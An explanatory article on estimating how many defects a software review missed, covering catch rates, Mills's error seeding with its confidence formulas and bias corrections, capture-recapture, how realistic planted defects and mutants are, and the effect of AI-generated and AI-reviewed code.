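# Error seeding and capture-recapture estimates of defects missed in software review

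## What a review misses and why it is hard to count

Error seeding and capture-recapture are methods for estimating how many defects a software review missed. A defect, also called a bug, fault or error, is a flaw in code or a design document that can make the software behave wrongly. Examples are a loop that reads one record too many and a specification that doesn't say how to handle an empty file. In a review, one or more people read the code or document and list the defects they find. Someone then decides whether to accept the work or return it to its author for rework.

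Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described a process he called an inspection. A trained moderator leads a small team through fixed steps: an overview, private preparation, a meeting to collect the defects, rework by the author, and a follow-up to check the repairs. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace how lighter practices displaced it. One influence was Votta's finding that people spotted most defects while preparing alone and few in the meeting. Most review now happens on pull requests, which are changes that developers propose on a platform such as GitHub. Colleagues comment on a change and approve it before it joins the main code.

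The catch rate, which research papers usually call effectiveness, is the share of the defects present that a reviewer, or a whole review, finds. If a module contains 40 defects and its reviewers report 10 of them, the catch rate is 25%. The other 30 are missed defects, which were in the module during the review but which nobody reported. Some will surface later, in testing or in customer use, and these are called escaped defects. The rest may stay in the code for as long as it exists.

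Counting the defects a review missed by waiting for them to surface is slow. The data set behind *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) pairs 212 code changes with the later changes that repaired defects in them. The median gap between the two is 88 days, the mean 158 and the longest 1,215. Most of the repairs were small, with 125 of the 212 rated as less than 15 minutes' work. The set includes only defects that were eventually found, so the 88-day median leaves out those still undiscovered.

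Nobody knows the total number of defects on the day of the review, so published catch rates depend on later counts. A team adds the defects that later checks and users find to those the review found, and treats the sum as the total. Fagan did this for a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. After six months of use, the count was 46 defects. Inspections had found 38 of them, so he reported a catch rate of 82%. But 46 is a minimum, and if ten more defects were still undiscovered, the true rate was 68%.

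Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, gathered the Aetna figure and many like it, and they acknowledge that the total is difficult to measure accurately in practice. The figures range from 19% in a Hewlett-Packard project, for defects that testing could also have found, to 93% in an IBM project in the United Kingdom. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, cite an average of 57% across the literature. Because the figures vary so widely, the average is not much use for interpreting the results of a single review.

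### Ten findings

What that person does hold is a list, and the natural thing is to count it. Say it has ten findings. The module may have contained 12 defects, in which case the readers did well and two remain. Or it may have contained 40, in which case they did badly and 30 remain. The list looks the same either way. In symbols, the number of findings F is the number of defects present N times the catch rate p:

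$$F = N \times p$$

The review supplies F and nothing else. Any N from ten upward fits, with a suitable p to go with it.

A short list of defects can be falsely reassuring. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, holds that with defects "no news is usually bad news". He describes a colleague who added several hundred lines to a program in one sitting and got no errors from the compiler. The colleague had put the new code inside a section that an existing instruction told the compiler to skip. Once he moved it out, the usual number of errors appeared.

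A long list of review comments can also mislead, because many of the comments do not concern defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for letting AI agents take over from human reviewers, cites work by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent dominate review comments. A pull request can collect thirty comments, none of which reports a defect. AI assistance may make this worse. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. Even a count of only true defects gives a typo in an error message the same weight as a flaw that corrupts customer records.

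The defects a review misses may also differ from the ones it finds. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) compares defects found before release with defects found afterwards. In C and C++ programs, the later ones were harder to find and took more time and more complex changes to repair. The comparison is about testing, not review, but there is no obvious reason to expect review to be better at catching such defects, since readers find the easy ones first.

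### What teams use instead

Because the raw count is so uninformative, teams compare it with a benchmark, most commonly the defect density of earlier projects, which is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. McConnell gives a hypothetical example. Version 1.0 of a product had 100,000 lines and 700 defects over its lifetime, or 7 per thousand lines. Version 2.0 added 50,000 lines and 475 defects, or 9.5 per thousand. Version 3.0 adds another 100,000 lines, and the team has found 600 defects so far. If the new code resembles the old, it should contain between 700 and 1,000 defects, so between 100 and 400 remain.

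That fourfold range rests on two data points, and more history would narrow it. McConnell imagines ten past projects that averaged 7.4 defects per thousand lines with a standard deviation of 0.4, which would put version 3.0 at roughly 700 to 780 defects. However much history there is, the estimate still assumes that the new code is like the old code. A manager worries most about the module that is unusually bad, perhaps because a new team wrote it in a hurry, and for that module the historical average is too low.

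Thresholds apply the same idea to the review itself. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) describe two versions in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. In one, the team compares the number of findings with the historical average. Far too many findings suggest a poor document and far too few suggest a poor inspection, and in both cases the team reads the document again. In the other, the team sets a lower and an upper limit on findings per page or per thousand lines.

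For example, a team might expect 8 to 15 findings per module. Careful readers who find all four defects in a clean module fall below the limit and have to read it again, although no defects remain. Careless readers who report only ten of the 40 defects in another module fall within the range, so that module passes. Briand and colleagues conclude that comparison with the average is reliable only when defect density is roughly constant across documents. A team that could count on that would have little need for the check. El Emam and colleagues describe the same weakness, noting that the method assumes reviews vary more than documents do.

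Limits also change how reviewers behave, because those who know that eight findings are enough to pass have a reason to stop at eight, whatever the state of the code. A cruder rule, from Gilb and Graham's 1993 textbook on inspection, is that the number of defects remaining is about the number found per page. El Emam and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence for it.

The easiest substitute is to ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. A reviewer who reports 15 defects and believes that this is 75% of them is estimating a total of 20, with five left. This works better than one might expect. El Emam and colleagues tried it in 1998 on 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer read one of three modules, between 375 and 666 lines long, in which the module's author or an experienced colleague had planted typical defects, and then estimated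 the percentage they had found.

The researchers scored the answers by relative error, (estimated defects − actual defects) / actual defects, so a negative value means an underestimate. The median was zero. The middle half of the answers ran from −25% to +21%, which for a module with ten defects means estimates between 7.5 and about 12. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, was far too pessimistic about their own reading and greatly overestimated the number of defects. Experience with the programming language or the application had no detectable effect on accuracy.

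This is a good result for a method that takes one question, and El Emam and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. But the median was zero because the errors of thirty people balanced out, and a team that asks one reviewer gets that person's error. The developers were also in a training session, where their answers had no consequences. On a project that is behind schedule, a reviewer who claims to have found 90% of the defects gives the team a reason to stop reviewing, a danger the paper discusses. The "actual" number of defects included only those put in on purpose and any others that participants reported, so a defect that was already in the module and that nobody noticed was not counted as missed.

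### Two ways to estimate the total

The Bosch researchers could score those opinions only because they had planted a known number of defects themselves. Error seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972, uses planted defects to estimate how many real ones a review missed. For example, someone plants 10 defects in the code before the review, without telling the readers what or where they are, and the readers find 5. They probably also caught about half of the real defects, the ones the author made unintentionally. If they found 20 real defects, the code held about 40, and about 20 are still there. The estimate depends on the planted defects being about as hard to find as the real ones, which is not easy to arrange.

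Capture-recapture doesn't require seeding errors, only two readers who work separately. Suppose each finds 20 defects, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 20, which suggests that she catches about half of all defects. Her own 20 are then about half the total, so the code held about 40. Together the readers found 30 different defects, so about 10 remain. Biologists devised the technique to count animals by trapping some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. A defect on both lists corresponds to a marked animal caught again. For lists of a given length, the smaller the overlap, the more defects probably remain. The estimate assumes that the readers work independently, so that one finding a defect doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, and that no defect is much harder to find than the rest.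 Real reviews often don't fully meet these assumptions.

### Code written by AI

Error seeding and capture-recapture reached software in the 1970s, when people wrote all the code and other people reviewed it. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Review has not kept pace. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed about 700 firms and found that adopting AI coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, while reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

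Some firms have responded by using AI to review code as well. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, published that November, in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate, but the practice is clearly not rare.

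This is a problem for all the usual substitutes. A team's record of defects per thousand lines, built from its own programmers' work, may not fit code from a model, and may stop fitting again when the next model arrives. Asking the reviewers also looks weaker, since only 26% of the people in Kerner's survey were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Planting defects and measuring the overlap between reviewers' lists do not rely on past projects or on anyone's confidence, which is a good reason to return to them. But if an AI reviewer tends to miss the same defects as the AI that wrote the code, or as a second AI reviewer, the two reviewers' lists will overlap too much and the estimate of remaining defects will be too low.

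## Estimating missed defects by planting known ones

Harlan Mills proposed planting known defects in a program to measure reviewers' catch rate, which can't be determined from their findings alone. A reviewer who finds 6 of 10 planted defects has a measured catch rate of 60%.

Mills set out the idea in an internal IBM paper, which he later reprinted in his collection *Software Productivity* (1988). Rudner's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares the method to biologists' census of marked animals, except that the marked animals come from outside, as if a biologist released extra marked fish into a lake instead of catching and marking fish already there.

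Mills, Rudner and most of the people who followed them were thinking about testing, where testers run a program to find failures. The same arithmetic applies when reviewers read code or a design document. The main practical difference is that testing can go on until it meets some target, while a review usually ends when the reviewers reach the last page.

### Running the exercise

Someone other than the reviewers should plant the defects before the review starts, because planted defects measure only the reading done after they are added. McConnell makes an exception for fully automated tests. A team can plant defects for these at almost any time because the tests, unlike a reviewer's first reading, can be repeated exactly.

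For each planted defect, the planter records the file and line, the original text, the altered text and what goes wrong as a result. The planter has to keep this record where the reviewers won't see it, and must not lose it, because it is the only reliable guide to removing the planted defects afterwards.

Reviewers must not know how many defects the planter put in or which ones they are. In Rudner's description, the debugger knows neither. If reviewers know that there are ten, they may keep reading until they have ten suspicious items and then stop. If they know that the planter likes to alter loop limits, they will check every loop limit. Either way, the planted defects become easier to find than the real ones, so the measured catch rate is too high and the estimate of missed defects is too low. If the planter's changes are recorded separately in version control, anyone who opens the file's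 history will see them.

It is probably fine for reviewers to know that defects are sometimes planted. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, but that should raise the catch rate for planted and real defects alike, so the estimate for that review still holds. The estimate would be a poor guide to reviews in which nobody plants defects.

The review then runs as usual. Afterwards someone compares the reviewers' reports with the record of planted defects and sorts them into planted defects, real defects and comments that don't concern a defect. Two reports of the same defect count once. The estimate is sensitive to this sorting. In the earlier example, reviewers found 20 real defects and 5 of 10 planted ones, for an estimate of 40. If the person counting also accepts comments that say only "looks odd" about two other planted defects, the planted score becomes 7 of 10 and the estimate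 drops to 29. The standard should be the same for both kinds of defect. Accepting vague comments on planted defects while requiring an exact diagnosis for real ones makes the review look better than it was.

The person who planted the defects removes them from the defect list before it goes to the author, so that nobody spends time repairing them.

### The estimate

Call the number of planted defects S and the number of them that reviewers found s. The catch rate for planted defects is s/S. If real defects are just as easy to find, the same rate applies to them, and the number of real defects found, F, is about N × s/S, where N is the number of real defects present. Solving for N gives

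$$\hat{N} = F \times \frac{S}{s}$$

The hat on the N marks it as an estimate. The estimate depends on the assumption that reviewers are as likely to find planted defects as real ones. Choosing defects that make this assumption plausible is a separate topic.

McConnell works an example for the same hypothetical product, whose past defect density suggested a total of 700 to 1,000 defects. The team planted 50 defects. When testing seemed nearly complete, testers had found 31 of them, along with 600 real defects. They had caught 62% of the planted defects, so the estimated total of real defects is 600 × 50/31, or about 968, of which about 368 are still undiscovered. The estimated total is near the top of the 700 to 1,000 range, which McConnell takes as a sign that this version is relatively buggy.

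### How far off the estimate can be

The 62% comes from only 50 planted defects, of which testers found 31. With another 50 of the same kind, the same testers might find 27 or 35. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 74%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Dividing the 600 real defects found by each end of the interval gives a total between about 810 and 1,250, so testers may have missed as few as 210 or as many as 650.

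That range is wide, but it would have been much wider if the team had planted only 10 defects. In the table, only the number planted changes, while the number of real defects found stays at 600 and the catch rate at about 62%.

| Planted | Found | 95% interval for the catch rate | Estimated real defects | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | 1,000 | 720 to 1,920 |
| 50 | 31 | 48% to 74% | 968 | 810 to 1,250 |
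| 200 | 124 | 55% to 68% | 968 | 880 to 1,090 |

With 10 planted defects, the number missed could be anywhere from 120 to 1,320, a range wide enough for a manager to justify either shipping or another month of testing. Planting 200 defects instead of 50 roughly halves the width of the interval for the catch rate. The ranges for missed defects extend further above the estimate than below it because a low catch rate raises the estimated total more than a high one lowers it.

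These ranges treat the 600 as exact and account for chance variation only in the planted defects found. That makes little difference with hundreds of real findings, but a review of one module produces far fewer, so chance variation in the real findings matters too.

Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to get correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both for tests of fixed size and for sequential tests, in which the results so far determine when to stop. The underlying distribution is the hypergeometric, which describes draws from an urn without replacement. Rudner also uses an urn, in which the planted defects are red balls and the real ones are white. A blindfolded person draws one ball for each defect the reviewers found.

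One common way to set limits from the urn is to try each possible number of white balls and discard those that would make the actual result too unlikely. In the example, reviewers found 5 of 10 planted defects and reported 25 defects in all, which gave an estimate of 20 missed. If the module held only 22 real defects, the reviewers would have found 25 of 32 defects, and the chance that 5 or fewer of those 25 were planted is under 2%. If it held 118 real defects, they would have found 25 of 128, and the chance that 5 or more were planted is just under 2.5%. Discarding the numbers of real defects for which either chance is below 2.5% leaves 23 to 117.

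So the reviewers missed somewhere between 3 and 97 defects. A range this wide is ordinary for a single review with ten planted defects, and it is a reason to hesitate before writing "20 missed" in a status report. The estimate also assumes that the planted defects were as hard to find as the real ones, and a confidence interval doesn't account for errors in that assumption.

### One planted defect more or less

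Rudner imagines a program with 80 real defects and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 defects, 6 of them planted. Rudner estimates the total, real and planted, as 25 × 20/6, or about 83, and then subtracts the 20 planted defects to get about 63 real ones. The formula above gives the same answer from the 19 real defects found, 19 × 20/6.

If 5 of the 25 defects the tester found had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80. With 4 it would have been 105. No estimate between these is possible because defects are counted in whole numbers, and Rudner calls this inaccuracy "integer error". Finding one more or one fewer planted defect changes the estimate by about a fifth or more.

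The example also shows that the plain ratio gives too high an estimate on average. The results of 4 and 6 are equally far from the ideal of 5, but their estimates, 105 and 63, average 84 rather than 80. Because the number of planted defects found is in the denominator, a count below 5 raises the estimate more than a count equally far above 5 lowers it.

Rudner's corrected estimator removes nearly all of this. In her notation, with planted and real defects counted together, it multiplies the number found plus one by the number planted plus one, divides by the number of planted defects found plus one, and subtracts one. Taking away the planted defects and simplifying leaves a formula that is easy to remember:

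$$\hat{N} = F \times \frac{S+1}{s+1}$$

The correction adds one to both planted counts and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. For her example this gives 19 × 21/7, or 57, which is further from the true 80 than the uncorrected 63. Both estimates are low because the tester was a little lucky with the planted defects, and the correction lowers every estimate. It improves the average estimate over many trials.

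She calculates the size of the effect for a larger case, equivalent to 210 real defects, 60 planted ones, and testers who find 60 defects in all. The plain ratio averages 224 real defects and the corrected one averages 210. This bias of 14 matters much less than the spread of the individual estimates. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 60. About nine times in ten, testers would find between 9 and 18 planted defects, which gives corrected estimates from 311 down to 135. For McConnell's figures, the correction changes the estimate from 968 to 956.

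There is some reason to leave the ratio uncorrected in a small review. Rudner found that when planted and real defects together number fewer than about 50, the uncorrected ratio has a lower mean squared error than the corrected one, even though it is too high on average. Most single modules fall below that number. A team would do well to commit to one formula in advance, so that nobody picks whichever gives the more welcome answer.

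Running the exercise with several people improves the estimate more than either formula does. When Rudner averaged the corrected estimates from three independent trials in her larger case, the standard deviation fell from 60 to about 35. Averaging the plain ratios reduces their spread in the same way but does not reduce their upward bias.

### When reviewers find none of the planted defects

If s, the number of planted defects found, is zero, the plain ratio requires dividing by zero. Rudner's convention is to replace the zero with one half. If a reviewer finds 25 real defects and none of the 20 planted ones, this gives an estimate of 25 × 20 / 0.5 = 1,000 defects in total, of which 980 are real. The corrected estimator needs no such substitution and gives 25 × 21 = 525 real defects.

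When two sensible formulas differ by almost a factor of two, it suggests that the data do not support an estimate, but they do support a lower limit. If the true catch rate were above 14%, the reviewer would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 planted defects. Since the reviewer found none, the 25 real findings are probably no more than 14% of the total, so the total is probably at least 180.

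A figure like that needs an explanation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer found 25 real defects but missed every planted one, perhaps because the planted defects were far more obscure than the real ones, or because the planter put them all in a file that the reviewer did not reach. In both cases the planting was faulty, and the number of real defects remains unknown.

### Mills's confidence statement

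Sometimes the question is whether the code is clean or nearly clean, rather than how many defects it contains. When reviewers find no real defects, F is zero and the formula returns zero, however many planted defects they found. A reviewer who found 12 of 19 planted defects and no real ones gets the same estimate as one who found 2 of 19 and no real ones.

Mills dealt with this by turning the exercise into a test of a claim. His procedure had three steps, which he called Assert, Insert and Test. Someone asserts that the program holds no more than K real defects. Someone inserts S planted ones. The testers then work until they have found every planted defect, and count the real defects they came across on the way. If they found more than K, the claim is false and that is the end of it. If they found K or fewer, the claim stands, and the National Bureau of Standards' *Validation, Verification,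 and Testing of Computer Software* (1981) gives the confidence in it as

$$C = \frac{S}{S+K+1}$$

Planting 19 defects gives a confidence of 19/20, or 95%, in a claim of zero real defects, and planting 99 gives 99%. For a claim of at most 10 real defects, planting 100 gives 90%, and planting 9 gives only 45%. To keep the confidence at 95%, a team needs 19 planted defects for a limit of zero and 19 more for each real defect allowed.

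To derive the formula, suppose the claim is false by the smallest possible margin, so the program has K + 1 real defects in addition to the S planted ones. If all the defects are equally easy to find, testers find them in random order. They stop at the last planted defect, so they miss a real defect only if the last defect in the order is real, which has probability (K + 1)/(S + K + 1). Otherwise they find all K + 1 real defects before they stop and disprove the claim, which has probability S/(S + K + 1). If the program has even more real defects, the false claim is easier to disprove, so the formula covers the worst case.

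C is therefore the chance that the procedure would have exposed a false claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 1 in 10 of a team's modules is clean at this stage and the rest each hold one real defect. A clean module always passes a test with 19 planted defects, and a module with one defect passes one time in 20. Out of 1,000 modules, 100 clean ones and 45 defective ones would pass, so a module that has passed with "95% confidence" has only a 69% probability of being clean. If half the modules were clean to begin with, that probability would be 95%.

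Mills also suggested plotting the current estimate after every discovery. If a team claims that there are no more than 4 real defects and plants 8, the estimate after finding 2 planted defects and 1 real one is 1 × 8/2, or 4. After 4 planted and 3 real, the estimate is 6, which is above the limit. If the team then finds the other 4 planted defects and no more real ones, the estimate falls to 3, and the team can accept the claim with a confidence of 8/13, or 62%. The National Bureau of Standards advises watching for an estimate that is high relative to the number planted, because the team is then unlikely to reach a useful confidence level. In that case, the team should repair the defects it has found and resume testing.

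The requirement to find every planted defect suits testing much better than review, because testing can continue until they are all found. A reviewer with a 62% catch rate has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding all 19 planted defects in one pass. Even at 90%, the chance is only about 1 in 7.

Mills's method can be extended to reviews that stop early. If reviewers found s of the S planted defects and no real ones, the confidence that there are no real defects is s/(S + 1), which is the chance that a single real defect would have been among those found. A report of no real defects from the reviewer who found 12 of 19 planted defects therefore gives 60% confidence that the code is clean, while the same report from the reviewer who found 2 gives 10%. Without the planted defects, nobody would have known that the second report was such weak evidence.

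### How many to plant

The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many planted defects reviewers find, and only indirectly on how many someone planted. A useful approximation for the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true number, is

$$\sqrt{(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{s}+\frac{1}{F}\right)}$$

where p is the catch rate. For a module with 40 real defects and a catch rate of 50%, F is about 20. With 10 planted defects the standard error is about 35% of the total, with 20 it is 27%, with 40 it is 22%, and with 80 it is 19%. Because of the term with F, no number of planted defects can bring it below 16%. So the first 20 or so are the most valuable, and beyond about 40, with twice as many planted as reviewers found real, the team is mostly adding work.

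Published advice recommends planting more defects than most reviews could handle. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, cites a warning by Schick and Wolverton that reviewers or testers should find more than 20 planted defects on average to keep the estimate close to unbiased. If they catch 50% of the planted defects, that means planting more than 40. Rudner chooses the precision she wants first and designs the test to achieve it. For a rough guess of 150 defects in all and a target standard deviation of 30, her curves give about 45 defects to plant and about 45 defects of either kind for the tester to find, about 13 of them planted.

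Planting 40 defects in a module with 40 real ones doubles what the reviewers have to find and write up. The ratio is worse in a cleaner module. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) reports that typical released software has between 1 and 10 defects per thousand lines. At the upper end, a 1,000-line module with 40 planted defects would contain four of them for every real one, and the reviewers would spend most of their attention on the planted ones.

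Lloyd and colleagues studied when planting defects is worth the extra detections it requires. They compared several ways of testing a program that fails at random moments, with and without planted defects. They counted planted and real detections equally and compared how precise an estimate each design gave for the same total number of detections. When testers had found only a small part of the defects, a small amount of planting greatly improved the estimate. When they had found around two thirds, planting brought no gain, because the added precision only just made up for the added detections. Simulations of programs with 400 real defects agreed with the formulas behind these results, except where both testing and planting were very light.

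Planting defects loses its value late in testing because, in these designs, testers can by then use the times of past failures to estimate how many defects remain. Failures become rarer as testers remove defects, and the speed of this decline shows roughly how many are left. Early in testing the decline is hard to see, and the estimate can even be infinite if failures happen to become more frequent. At that stage, testers can measure the catch rate directly by planting a few defects.

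Most reviews produce only a list of defects, with no record of the order or pace in which the reviewer found them. The finding about the early stage therefore still applies fairly well to reviews, but the advice to stop planting after two thirds applies only if the team has other evidence about the catch rate, such as a second reader's independent list. The flat cost per detection may not fit reviews either, because noting one more defect takes a minute, whereas tracing a failure in a running program can take a day.

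A team that can't plant 40 defects in one module can instead plant three in each of 15 reviews, for a total of 45. If reviewers find 27 of them, the team's catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 73%. This rate describes the team's average review, so it can be wrong for a particular one. If a tired reviewer finds few defects in a module, dividing that number by the average rate gives too low an estimate of the module's defects. The three defects planted in that module might reveal the problem, but they are too few to do so reliably.

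### Taking the planted defects out

McConnell lists two common problems with planting defects. Teams forget to remove them, and removing them introduces new ones. The planted defects most likely to be left in are those the testers missed, which in his example are 19 of the 50. If the record of planted defects is lost, or the person who planted them leaves the company, little would stop those 19 from reaching customers.

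McConnell's rule is that each planted defect should consist only of one or two added lines. For instance, a planter might add a line inside a loop that resets a running total to zero. Deleting that line restores the program exactly. If the planter had instead rewritten a twelve-line calculation to introduce an error, someone would have to put the old version back by hand, possibly after a colleague had changed three of those lines for an unrelated reason. McConnell wants every planted defect removed before final system testing, so that the last tests run on the code customers will get.

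A team that follows the rule strictly will plant a narrower range of defects than its programmers produce. Many real defects are omissions, such as a missing check for an empty file, and omissions are hard to plant by adding lines.

Planting defects can be safer in reviews than in testing, because reviewers don't need a working program. The planter can put the defects into a copy for the reviewers, and the author can repair the real defects in the original, which never contains a planted one. This is straightforward for a design document or for a module that reviewers read as a file.

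Keeping planted defects out of the product is harder on a platform where reviewers approve the same branch (a parallel version of the code) that is then merged into the main code. A reviewer who misses a planted defect and approves the branch may send the defect into the product. The planter has to block the merge until the planted defects are removed, and then compare the cleaned branch with a saved copy of the original. Every remaining difference should be a repair that somebody can identify.

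## Making planted defects as hard to find as real ones

The planting estimate assumes that reviewers catch planted and real defects at the same rate. The formula shows how far wrong it goes when they don't. Write p_real for the catch rate on real defects and p_planted for the catch rate on planted ones. Reviewers find about N × p_real of the N real defects, and the share of planted defects they find, s/S, is about p_planted. Substituting both gives

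$$\hat{N} = F \times \frac{S}{s} \approx N \times \frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{planted}}}$$

The estimated number of real defects equals the true number times the catch rate for real defects divided by the catch rate for planted ones. Suppose a module holds 40 real defects and 10 planted ones, and reviewers catch 16 of the real ones (40%) and 8 of the planted ones (80%). The estimate is 16 × 10/8, or 20, which is half the true number. If the planted defects had been so obscure that reviewers caught only 2 of them, the estimate would have been 80, twice the true number.

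Most people who run the exercise want the number of missed defects, and the error there is larger. In the first case the estimate implies 4 missed defects when there are 24. In general, the estimated number of missed defects divided by the actual number is about

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}/(1-p_{\text{real}})}{p_{\text{planted}}/(1-p_{\text{planted}})}$$

In error seeding, the ratio of the estimated number of missed defects to the actual number is the odds that reviewers find a real defect divided by the odds that they find a planted one. If they find 40% of real defects and 80% of planted ones, the odds are 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the estimate is one sixth of the actual number. The estimate can be far off even when reviewers find most defects. If they find 90% of real defects and 95% of planted ones, the estimated total is only 5% too low, but the estimated number of missed defects is less than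 half the actual number.

Planting more defects doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

### Looking real and being as hard to find

Planted defects don't have to look real for the formula to work, as long as reviewers catch them as often as real ones. Even realistic planted defects will spoil the estimate if reviewers catch them twice as often as real ones. Researchers who make artificial defects usually check whether people can tell them from real ones, which doesn't show that reviewers catch both equally often.

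For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience judged whether defects were real or synthetic, working from a pool of 400 that was half GitHub issues and half synthetic defects. They were right in 55% of 377 judgments, and labeled 65% of the real defects and 55% of the synthetic ones as real. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar exercise with judges who had more than five years of Python experience, and found no evidence that they could reliably tell defects injected by a language model from natural ones. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), reviewers could not reliably tell 12 injected performance defects from 12 natural ones, though the paper notes that this does not show the two groups to be equally difficult.

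The caution applies to all three studies, because the judges knew that a defect was present and only had to guess where it came from. The judges for *SWE-Synth* also had a short description of it. A reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong. Passing such a test does rule out one problem, that reviewers might recognise planted defects as planted and look for more of the same sort.

### Easy, medium and hard defects

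*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example of a good match between planted and real defects. A program contains 2,000 defects, including 100 planted ones, and Rudner divides them into 1,200 easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. A tester finds 580 defects, of which 480 are easy, 100 are medium and none are hard.

The 100 planted defects match the program's mix of difficulty, with 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard. The tester should therefore find about 24 easy and 5 medium planted defects, or 29 in total. The estimate is 580 × 100/29, or 2,000. This is correct even though the tester found no hard defects, because missing the 10 hard planted ones lowered the measured catch rate to match the rate for real defects.

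Suppose the planter had made all 100 planted defects easy to find. The tester would have found about 40 of them. If the tester still found 580 real defects, the estimate would be 580 × 100/40, or 1,450. That is 550 lower than before, although the program had not changed.

Nobody knows the mix of undiscovered defects that the planted ones should match. A team's records can guide the choice, but they contain too few hard defects, because people often fail to find them. Rudner also assumes that people can categorize a defect correctly on sight, but the experiments on planted defects give some reason to doubt that they can.

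### Writing defects by hand and by mechanical edit

The person planting defects can write them by hand or generate them by mutation, which means making small mechanical edits to correct code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, changing a constant by one, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant. Knight and Ammann (1985) tested some simple planting rules by experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*.

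Mutation takes little effort and anyone can repeat it exactly, but some mutants don't compile and others behave just like the original program. Mutants of the second kind contain no defect for reviewers to find, so each one counts as a miss, which lowers the measured catch rate and raises the estimated total number of defects.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants, hand-planted defects and real defects using eight C programs. The largest, Space, from the European Space Agency, has 5,905 lines and came with 38 real defects found during testing and use. The other seven have between 137 and 513 lines each and came with 132 hand-planted defects, written by ten people who tried to make them as realistic as possible. The researchers generated mutants of all eight programs, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each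 program, and recorded what share of the defects each set exposed.

In Space, the average test set exposed 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real defects, so the mutants closely matched the real defects. In the seven small programs, the average test set exposed between 90% and 99% of the mutants, depending on the program, but only between 63% and 93% of the hand-planted defects. On average, a single test exposed a real defect in Space 14% of the time and a hand-planted defect in the small programs 3.5% of the time. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted defects were harder to detect than real ones. Planting defects like these would make an estimate too high.

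John Musa, a pioneer of software reliability engineering, held the opposite view, that planted defects are easier to find than real ones. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because of how the small programs got their defects. The people who originally prepared those programs discarded about 38% of the candidates because 350 or more tests exposed them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Since they discarded more easy candidates than hard ones, it isn't surprising that the rest were difficult to find. Those defects are weak evidence about the ones a colleague would write quickly on request. Andrews and colleagues think it is probably difficult for people to judge how detectable a planted defect is.

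The comparison also has only one program with real defects, and that program is more than ten times the size of any of the others. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more material, with 357 real defects from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines, and 230,000 mutants. For each real defect, they compared the developers' test suite before and after someone added a test that exposes the defect. If the added test also caught mutants that the earlier suite had missed, they called the real defect coupled to those mutants.

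Just and colleagues found that 73% of the real defects were coupled to mutants. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of edit, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all, which the researchers regard as an inherent limit of the technique. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real defects, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the code each suite ran.

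That correlation is enough for choosing between two test suites, but not for estimating the total number of defects. Suppose one suite catches 90% of mutants and 60% of real defects, and another catches 60% of mutants and 40% of real defects. Mutants rank the two correctly, but an estimate of total real defects based on mutants would be a third too low for both.

### Tests and readers

Both of these studies measured tests, and there is no good reason to expect their catch rates to carry over to people or AI models that read code. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one, so a reversed comparison that looks odd on the page is much easier for a reader to catch but no easier for a test. Omissions are harder for readers. If a program lacks a check for an empty file, a test that supplies an empty file will expose the problem immediately, while a reader has to notice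 that the check is missing.

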